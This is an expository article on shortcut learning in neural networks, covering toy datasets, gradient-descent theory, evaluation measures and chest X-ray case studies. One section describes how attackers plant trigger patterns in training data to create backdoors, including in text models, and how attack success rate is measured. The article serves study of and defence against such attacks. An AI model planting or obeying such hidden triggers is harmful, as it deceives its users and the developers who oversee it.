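# Shortcut learning in neural networks: how simple patterns win, what they break, and how they are used for protection

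## What a shortcut is

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work. For example, a network that sorts animal photographs may identify cows by the grass around them and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Researchers have found shortcuts in image classifiers, language models and game-playing programs, and have given the problem many names, including dataset bias, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was following the questioners' facial expressions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped these cases under one term and gave a definition that later work builds on.

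### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. For a classification task, people collect inputs, such as photographs, and label each one with the right answer. Training starts from random parameters. The network computes outputs for a batch of inputs, and a formula called the loss measures, as a single number, how far those outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent then changes every parameter slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η is the step size. Many such steps turn a random function into one that fits the labels.

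The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the labels, so two rules that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss. Which rule the network learns depends on its architecture, the data, the loss and the optimisation procedure together. It often learns the simplest rule that fits the training data.

To check the result, developers hold back a random part of the data, the test set, and measure accuracy there. Training and test examples are then i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), which means that they are drawn independently from the same source. As D'Amour, Heller and colleagues explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a good score amounts to a guarantee only about average performance on future data from that source. It rules out a network that has merely memorised its training examples,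 but the network may still rely on grass, because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and also show cows on grass.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good test scores. They showed that changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters, can produce a model with different shortcuts.

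Data from a different distribution can distinguish such models. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write the i.i.d. condition as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where P is the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. When the two sides differ, the test data are out of distribution, or o.o.d. Such data distinguish the models only if the shortcut fails on them. Photographs taken in another country with other cameras would not show whether a model relies on grass if the cows there also stood on grass.

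### Stars, moons and four kinds of rule

Geirhos and colleagues built a small dataset to demonstrate shortcut learning. Each image is 200 by 200 pixels and contains one white star or moon. In the 4,000 training images, half stars and half moons, the stars appear only in the top right or bottom left quarter and the moons only in the top left or bottom right. The researchers trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. After five passes through the data, it classified every training image correctly, and it did very well on new images with the same arrangement. On 2,000 test images in which either shape could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

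A rule that uses only location would also produce that figure. When positions are random, a star lands in one of the "star" quarters about half the time, so the rule is right about half the time.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules into four nested sets, which the same example illustrates. The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image has a white pixel, which fails even on the training images because moons are white too. The second set contains the rules that classify the training images correctly. Some of these work on no other images because they depend on accidents of particular training images. The third set contains the rules that also classify i.i.d. test images correctly. These include going by shape, going by location, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. The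 innermost set contains the intended solution, shape, which still works when position and size change. Shortcuts are the rules that work on i.i.d. test images but are not the intended solution.

A second network in the experiment scored 100% on both the training images and the rearranged ones. It was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position, and it averaged the filter responses over the whole image before answering, so it had little information about location. This shows that a network's architecture can prevent it from using a shortcut. However, the network may not have relied on shape. The test randomised position but not size, so a network that measured the amount of white would have scored just as well.

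Overfitting and shortcut learning both reduce accuracy on new data, but they are different faults. An overfitted model already fails on new examples from the same source as its training data, and training on more examples from that source usually helps. More of the same data does nothing against a shortcut, because another 4,000 images with the stars in their old quarters would still fit the location rule. Shortcuts also differ from random error. Any model makes some mistakes on blurred pictures or mislabelled examples, and these follow little pattern. The location rule's mistakes are so regular that one can list the images it will get wrong before running it. This regularity makes shortcuts useful to anyone who wants to control a model's behaviour.

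Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by seeing fine differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, places the experiment in an Oxford laboratory. The story is better as an illustration than as evidence because it comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, which its source confirmed by email in 2019, and not from a published study.

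### Whose intention

Under this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the intended solution, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose someone takes the same 4,000 images, with the same split into two classes, but wants a network that reports which diagonal of the canvas the object lies on. Location is now the intended feature, and a network that relies on shape has taken the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a similar example with photographs of birds, where the background is spurious for judging the bird but relevant for judging its habitat.

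Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, take the objection much further. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers to see how researchers used the term, and found the causal definition in only 12 of them (4%). In 44% of the papers, "spurious" meant that the correlation did not generalise, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it (some papers used more than one meaning).

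These standards disagree with one another. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide rise and fall together because the phase of the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, yet a model could predict the tidal range from brightness fairly well. Conversely, online abuse does target minorities, so a mention of a minority group is a stable sign of a toxic comment, but a filter that uses this sign will censor harmless comments by and about those groups. Requiring a rule to generalise does not resolve the disagreement by itself, because any given correlation fails in some possible data distributions. Somebody has to choose which changes the rule should still work under.

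Attempts at a formal definition have the same problem. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) notes that the field still has no agreed definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the target that the core part lacks, and in deployment it must carry none. Read strictly, this definition excludes the stars and moons dataset, because shape completely determines the label there and location adds no information.

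The definition does fit a case that D'Amour and colleagues discuss, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the model with the best i.i.d. score would have to use the ink. In the stars and moons example, the network learns the shortcut even though it is only as accurate as the intended rule on i.i.d. data.

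Li and colleagues define a shortcut by the model's behaviour. To compare two features, they take pairs of inputs that agree in one and differ in the other, and check whether the model's answers differ when the true labels do. Their measure of shortcut bias runs from 0 to 1. If location is compared with shape, a network that used only location would score 1, and one that used only shape would score 0.

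Bell and Wang are right that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data, so neither a network nor a person inspecting the dataset can tell a shortcut from the right rule using the training data alone. Separating them requires an architecture that cannot use location, added examples in which the two features disagree, or a person who knows what the labels are for. But once the designers have stated which rule they want and which changes it should survive, anyone can objectively measure whether the model follows it.

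### Who put it there

Most shortcuts get into the data unintentionally. Some reflect real patterns in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people gathered the data. In an example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, every waterbird picture has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Similarly, hospital markers on chest X-rays let a network identify the hospital instead of the disease.

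An attacker can create the same situation on purpose by adding a pattern, called the trigger, to a small number of training examples and giving them a label the attacker chooses. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label. The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Du and colleagues described this in 2022 as the deliberate insertion of shortcuts, with examples such as a pair of double quotation marks or a change in the style of a text. They also pointed out that a model's owner can use the same method for protection. The owner trains a secret trigger into the model as a watermark. If an unauthorised user is later found with the model, the model's response to the trigger supports the owner's claim.

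Watermarks are one of several defensive uses of shortcuts. Defenders also alter data before releasing it, so that a model trained on it learns the alteration and little else, or build a shortcut into a model so that attacks will exploit it. Planting a known shortcut in a dataset to study it, as Geirhos and colleagues did with their stars, is also benign.

Whether a planted rule counts as a shortcut depends on whose intentions are used to judge it. An attacker intends the model to learn the rule "trigger means this label", which is a shortcut only for the people who wanted an ordinary classifier. A successful backdoor also leaves the ordinary rule in place and adds a second one, so the model still performs well for everyone who does not know the trigger. The star-and-moon network, by contrast, had not learned to classify by shape, so it had nothing to fall back on when location failed.

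### Three measures

For this reason, a single accuracy figure is not enough. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the model gets right. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) forms these groups by combining each label with each value of the spurious feature, so that examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label get their own groups. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for backdoor attacks and defences, defines attack success rate as the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class.

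The counts below are invented. They describe a model that relies on location, tested on images that mostly keep the old arrangement. An attacker has also trained the model to answer "moon" whenever a small grey square appears in the corner.

| Test images | Number | Answer counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars in their usual quarters | 450 | "star" | 446 | 99.1% |
| Stars elsewhere | 50 | "star" | 20 | 40.0% (worst-group accuracy) |
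| Moons in their usual quarters | 450 | "moon" | 444 | 98.7% |
| Moons elsewhere | 50 | "moon" | 30 | 60.0% |
| All ordinary images | 1,000 | correct answer | 940 | 94.0% (clean accuracy) |
| The 500 stars again, with the grey square | 500 | "moon" | 480 | 96.0% (attack success rate) |

The last row leaves out the moons, following *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text that counts only inputs from outside the target class. A model with the same clean results and no backdoor would call 34 of the 500 stars "moon" by ordinary error, a rate of 6.8%. Including the moons, 474 of which it correctly calls "moon", would raise its apparent attack success rate to 50.8%, even though the grey square had no effect on it.

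Trained networks can have gaps between average and worst-group accuracy as wide as the one in the table. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The network's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The researchers could compute the second figure only because they already suspected that gender might serve as a shortcut for hair colour. Measuring attack success rate likewise requires knowing the trigger, which at first only the attacker knows. A developer who neither suspected the shortcut nor knew the trigger would see only the 94.0% in the table.

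## Toy datasets with one easy and one hard feature

To find out why networks learn shortcuts, researchers build datasets in which they control how well the easy feature predicts the label and how hard the other feature is to learn. They can't control these in real photographs of animals, where the easy feature might be the background and the hard one the animal's shape. The smallest of these datasets has only two numbers per example, so one can follow the training by hand.

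### Following a linear classifier step by step

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose every training input is (3, 1) when the label y is +1 and (−3, −1) when y is −1. Either feature alone is enough to determine the label. The first feature, which is three times as large, will be the shortcut.

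The margin m of an example is its score multiplied by its label y, so a positive margin means a right answer. With weights w₁ and w₂, every example here has a margin of 3w₁ + w₂. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. For each example x, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction y·x, scaled by 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is one half at a margin of zero, close to one for a badly wrong answer and close to zero for a confidently right one.

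In this dataset, y·x is (3, 1) for every example. If the weights start at zero, each training step adds some multiple of (3, 1) to them, so they always have the form (3c, c). The margin is then 9c + c = 10c, and nine tenths of it comes from the first feature. The feature's size counts twice because it increases both the weight and the input that the weight multiplies. If the first feature reverses at test time, y·x becomes (−3, 1) and the margin becomes −9c + c = −8c, so the model gets every example wrong even though the second feature still predicts the right label.

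If the first feature instead points the wrong way in 10% of the training examples, y·x is (−3, 1) for those examples. The shortcut alone can then reach only 90% accuracy, while the second feature still reaches 100%. At the first step all margins are zero, so each example's y·x counts equally in the update, which is proportional to 0.9·(3, 1) + 0.1·(−3, 1) = (2.4, 1). The weight on the shortcut therefore grows 2.4 times as fast as the weight on the second feature, even though the shortcut is less accurate.

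This lead does not last, because the majority examples contribute less to each update as their margins grow, while the minority examples, which the classifier gets wrong, contribute more. The table shows the calculation with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Shortcut's part of the score, 3w₁ | Second feature's part, w₂ | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.41 | −0.31 |
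| 10 | 1.51 | 0.30 | 1.82 | −1.21 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 9.9 |

The second feature overtakes the shortcut after about a hundred steps, and from then on the classifier gets every training example right. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when some linear classifier can get every example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, the classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example. Here that solution is (0, 1), because any weight on the first feature would move the boundary closer to either the majority or the minority, so in the limit of training the classifier ignores the shortcut.

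Training approaches this limit very slowly. Late in training, the two groups' pushes on the first weight cancel when 0.9·e^(−3w₁) = 0.1·e^(3w₁). This gives 3w₁ = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, and the shortcut's part of the score stays there. It becomes less important only because the second weight keeps growing. The pushes shrink exponentially as the margins grow, so the second weight grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. The shortcut's part falls to a tenth of the second feature's after about a million steps, and to a twentieth after about 58 billion. Soudry and colleagues showed that, in general, the distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks as 1/log t after t steps. The loss shrinks much faster, as 1/t, so a developer who stops when the loss looks negligible will stop long before the shortcut has gone.

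The weight left on the first feature is harmless if that feature only reverses sign at test time, because such inputs look like the minority training examples. The weight can cause errors if the feature is also larger than it was in training. For example, the classifier would misclassify y·(−30, 1) until about the millionth training step.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same kind of dataset as a simplified version of classifying cows and camels on grass and sand. They proved that the slow decay occurs in a wider class of easy tasks, and that the decay is slower when the shortcut is more reliable. To look for the effect in neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the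 agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained on the unequal data still relied more on the shortcut, both with handwritten digits and with the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

They also found a reason even the maximum-margin solution may use a shortcut. Real examples vary, and a classifier needs larger weights to separate many varied examples by the intended feature alone than to separate a few. It can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and the intended feature only for the minority. The maximum-margin solution has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, so it uses this combination. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) gives a linear example in which the model classified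 the majority by the shortcut and overfitted the rest, even though a perfect stable feature was available. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so more training would not have fixed this. The two-number example cannot show this effect, because all its minority examples of a given class are the same point.

### When the easy feature has a simpler shape

The easy feature above was easy only because it was larger. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used features that differ in the shape of the rule they require. They were studying simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest feature that lowers the training error.

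Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature. In their linear feature, one class lies below zero and the other above it, so a single threshold separates them. In their "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the line, so separating them takes four thresholds. Anyone can count the pieces without training a network, so the definition of "simple" on these datasets does not depend on what a network learns.

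Their main dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and each predicted the label perfectly. To see which ones a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label, and measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The result fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the linear feature but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all 49 slab features. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide fully connected network ignored the slab features even when there were 249 of them. The slabs were not too hard to learn, because networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy.

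An image version gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten zero or one on top and a photograph of a car or a truck below. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In the experiments so far, ignoring the complex features did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and combined it with 7-slab features that predicted all of them. Fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test set, and about 50% once the researchers shuffled the linear feature. On the training set they scored between 98.4% and 99.9%. Instead of learning the slabs, they had evidently fitted most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong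 in a way that did not work on new examples. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not help. On the noiseless datasets, neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs made the models use the slabs.

The team also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset. After training, the weights on the linear feature are large, while those on a 3-slab feature have barely changed from their random starting values. The number of training steps the proof covers does not grow with the number of features, so the proof describes early learning. The worked example shows that early learning can differ from the result of training indefinitely.

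The definition also has a narrow range. It works for slabs, but nobody counted the linear pieces needed to tell cars from trucks. The researchers assumed that the digits were simpler, which is plausible. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) made a similar criticism in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They argued that earlier studies had to use partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature, and they gave a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer.

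### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treated features as varying by degree in predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They raised a feature's availability by multiplying it by a larger factor, like the 3 in the worked example, and lowered it by passing the feature through layers of random nonlinear functions that the network would have to undo.

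Hermann and colleagues generated 3,200 training examples, each with two noisy features embedded in a 100-dimensional input. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut matched it at most that often. Because the features are noisy, the best possible classifier may use both, so some reliance on the shortcut is legitimate. The researchers therefore calculated the optimal classifier and compared its predictions with the network's on a 30 by 30 grid of feature values. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

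When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied mainly on it even when it was less predictive. For instance, networks were biased toward a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplitude of the core feature, and deeper networks were more biased. Linear models had relatively little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones, was enough to create it.

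The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape carried one of the two features. When the circle was four times the size of the square, ResNet-18, a common image network, was biased towards the circle's colour even when the square's colour was more predictive. This may help explain why image networks so often rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of the picture than the object.

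The finding about linear models seems to contradict the worked example, where nine tenths of a linear classifier's margin came from the larger feature. Noise probably explains the difference. The two features in the worked example were identical except in size, so many weightings fitted the data equally well, and the path of training determined which one the model reached. When the classes are noisy and overlap, there is one best weighting, and a linear model that trains long enough approaches it whatever the features' sizes.

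Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that describes how very wide networks learn. They prove that a two-layer linear network is unbiased and that, for equally predictive features, a ReLU network is always biased towards the more available one. The proof assumes a very wide network, very little noise and a simplified formula for the kernel. It also uses an unusual measure of bias, which is how the shape of the learned function responds to rescaling a feature. A linear network counts as unbiased because its function can only change in overall strength, but that function can still weight the larger feature nine to one, as in the worked example. For ReLU networks, the two features' sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

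The researchers set each feature's availability in the artificial datasets before training, so it does not depend on what the networks learned. With natural images, they had to infer availability from the trained networks' behaviour. Networks trained on photographs of birds used the background more than its predictivity justified, so the researchers concluded that the background was more available than the bird. That inference is circular on its own, but they supported it by changing the pictures. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background.

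*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's availability, when measured from a network's behaviour, rises with the shortcut's correlation with the label, so the measurement partly reflects predictivity. Availability also depends on the architecture. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) put a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a different place for each class. Vision transformers, which compare parts of the image from all over it, relied on the white patch most, and convolutional networks relied on it least.

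### A proof that the shortcut comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that the easy feature wins in a nonlinear network. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The other numbers are noise.

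Here "simple" is defined independently of training. The shortcut is a linear function of the input, while XOR is quadratic, equal to minus the product of two inputs. The network has two layers, both trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a fresh random batch of examples at each step.

The proof follows the weights through two phases. At the start, the third number correlates with the label, so training steadily pushes every neuron to use it. Neither the first number nor the second correlates with the label on its own, so training pushes a neuron towards XOR only to the extent that its random starting weights already combine the two correctly, which they do only slightly. Both kinds of weight grow geometrically, but the shortcut has a head start that grows with the square root of d.

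In the second phase, the shortcut is strong enough to give the majority examples large margins, so they contribute very little to the gradient, like the majority in the worked example. This slows the shortcut's growth, but it also removes most of the gradient towards XOR, which came mainly from those examples. By the time the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows.

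The theorem's strongest assumption is that the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. The theorem also describes the network at a particular time, not at the end of training. For a fixed minority share λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron. In the calculation, the shortcut stops growing when its contribution to the score reaches ln((1−λ)/λ), because the minority and majority examples then push it equally in opposite directions. XOR can then grow at a rate of 2λ(1−λ)·ln((1−λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 with a 10% minority and about 0.09 with a 1% minority, so XOR would grow less than a quarter as fast with the smaller minority.

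In the simulations, which used 100-dimensional inputs, XOR did overtake the shortcut once the minority was large enough. Several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500 while others kept the shortcut, so the network ended up with separate groups of neurons for the two rules.

### How the amount of data changes the answer

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines how the size of the dataset affects which feature a network learns to use. It treats learning as compression. Suppose a sender must transmit labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can first transmit a rule for predicting the labels, then only the information needed to correct its predictions. Describing a rule p takes L(p) bits, regardless of the number of examples, and using it takes D(p) more bits per label than the best possible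 predictions would. With N examples, the part of the message length that depends on the rule is L(p) + N·D(p). The paper assumes that a trained network behaves like the rule with the lowest total.

In an invented example, a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while the intended rule takes 1,050 bits and wastes 0.1 per label. The shortcut uses fewer total bits until 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500 examples, when the intended rule's savings on labels offset its longer description. A third rule identifies the hospital or camera behind each image and uses it to predict the label perfectly. It takes 9,050 bits and wastes none, so it uses the fewest total bits beyond 8,000 / 0.1 = 80,000 examples. The intended rule therefore uses the fewest only between 2,500 and 80,000 examples. Adding data at first removes the simple shortcut but eventually favors the complex one.

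The account also explains why adding more images of the same kind would not lead a network to use shape in the stars and moons dataset. Location predicts every label correctly in such images, so shape has no accuracy advantage to offset its larger fixed penalty for complexity.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. The digit's colour was the simple shortcut, and small watermarks at the edge of the image were the complex one, because a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. As predicted, networks abandoned colour sooner when it was noisier, and switched to watermarks later when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

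That agreement is impressive, but a "simple" rule here means one that this kind of network learns from few examples. To estimate L(p), the researchers trained the same kind of network on data in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up its excess error on new examples until it had learned the rule. (Some defences against poisoned data also use speed of learning, as a warning sign.) The account still makes a real prediction, because it uses measurements of each feature alone to forecast what happens when the features compete. It does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. It also assumes that each candidate rule uses a single feature and predicts abrupt switches, but the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next.

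### When the shortcut has nothing left to learn

In the worked example, the minority examples eventually shifted the classifier away from the shortcut because the majority examples had almost stopped changing its weights. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, call this state shortcut saturation and argue that it can help a network learn the intended rule.

They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on lists of five integers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, and it agreed with the label in a chosen share r of the 16,384 training examples. A run succeeded if the network, at any recorded point, got all 2,048 examples right in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded. An attention head is a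 component that selects which parts of the input to combine.

| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A more reliable shortcut thus kept the smaller network from learning the sum but helped the larger one learn it. With r = 0.9, the larger networks first learned the shortcut and got almost every minority example wrong. Most of them later learned the sum, after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the data.

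Chou and Hoang compared the gradients from the two groups of examples at the end of training. With r = 0.9, the minority's gradient was 8.8 times as large as the majority's in the small network and 16.8 times as large in the larger one. If these are averages per example, as seems likely from the values, the small network's ratio is close to the 9 we would expect when the two groups' total gradients cancel, since the majority has nine times as many examples. The small network's gradients also pointed in almost opposite directions, so it was stuck in a balance like the one that holds the shortcut's weight in place in the worked example. Only the larger network's ratio was clearly above 9. Chou and Hoang suggest that its second layer could learn the sum while the first kept the shortcut, but their evidence is correlational, and they did not test this explanation by intervening on the gradients.

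This result is compatible with the XOR theorem, in which a saturated shortcut keeps the network from learning the intended rule. In the theorem, the minority's share of the examples can shrink towards zero, so minority examples have little total influence even if each one has a strong effect on training. Chou and Hoang instead kept at least 10% of the examples in the minority and trained for 15,000 passes over the same data.

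The successes were often unstable. With stronger weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, 21 of 30 larger networks reached a perfect score at r = 0.9, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance. Depth also didn't help in every task. In one of the four, which used the remainder after division by three, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer network in 27%.

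When r = 0.5, the largest number does not predict the label, so the networks trained on balanced data had no shortcut to learn. Their failure is therefore not evidence that balanced data cause shortcut learning. They failed because the parity of a sum is hard to learn from scratch, and a partly correct rule may have helped the other networks start learning it. On an easier version with integers below 11, the larger network succeeded in all ten of its balanced runs.

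## Unplanned shortcuts in chest X-rays and bird photographs

Unlike researchers who build toy datasets around a shortcut they chose, developers who train on hospital records have to discover the shortcut, often after the model has failed somewhere else. Two studies of chest X-ray classifiers, from 2018 and 2020, show how this happens.

### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether pneumonia detectors still worked on patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept Indiana for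 testing.

They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the first figure was misleading, because the AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone.

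The pooled score can exceed both because pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's data, where 34.2% of images were labeled with it, than in NIH's, where 1.2% were. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and its labels also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. As a result, about nine tenths of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and four fifths of the others from NIH. Most pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without therefore include one from each hospital, and a model that can tell the hospitals apart ranks nearly all of those pairs correctly. Ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

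A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions, on average.

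This shows that the pneumonia network could have relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, but doesn't prove that it did. To test that, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
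|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network's internal scores rose and its Indiana scores fell. The Indiana scores are based on only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences between them are uncertain. The rise in the internal scores is well beyond chance.

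Training at a single hospital would not avoid the problem. A network could perfectly tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards apart from those taken in its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the hospital stored one department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

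The shortcut made the internal score a poor predictor of performance at other hospitals, but pooling the hospitals' data may still have been the best choice because the extra data may have improved the network. In Indiana, the pooled network scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained at a single hospital, although the small sample makes this ranking uncertain.

### COVID-19 classifiers and the edges of the picture

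In 2020, many research groups built COVID-19 detectors by taking all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. Any difference between the collections then predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this kind for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). It combined 408 positive images, which other researchers had gathered from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They made a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer spurious differences.

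DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on the two datasets reached AUCs of 0.995 and 0.992 on new images from their own sources, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other dataset. Simpler networks had the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling did not explain it.

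They first looked for the cues with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. Next they trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

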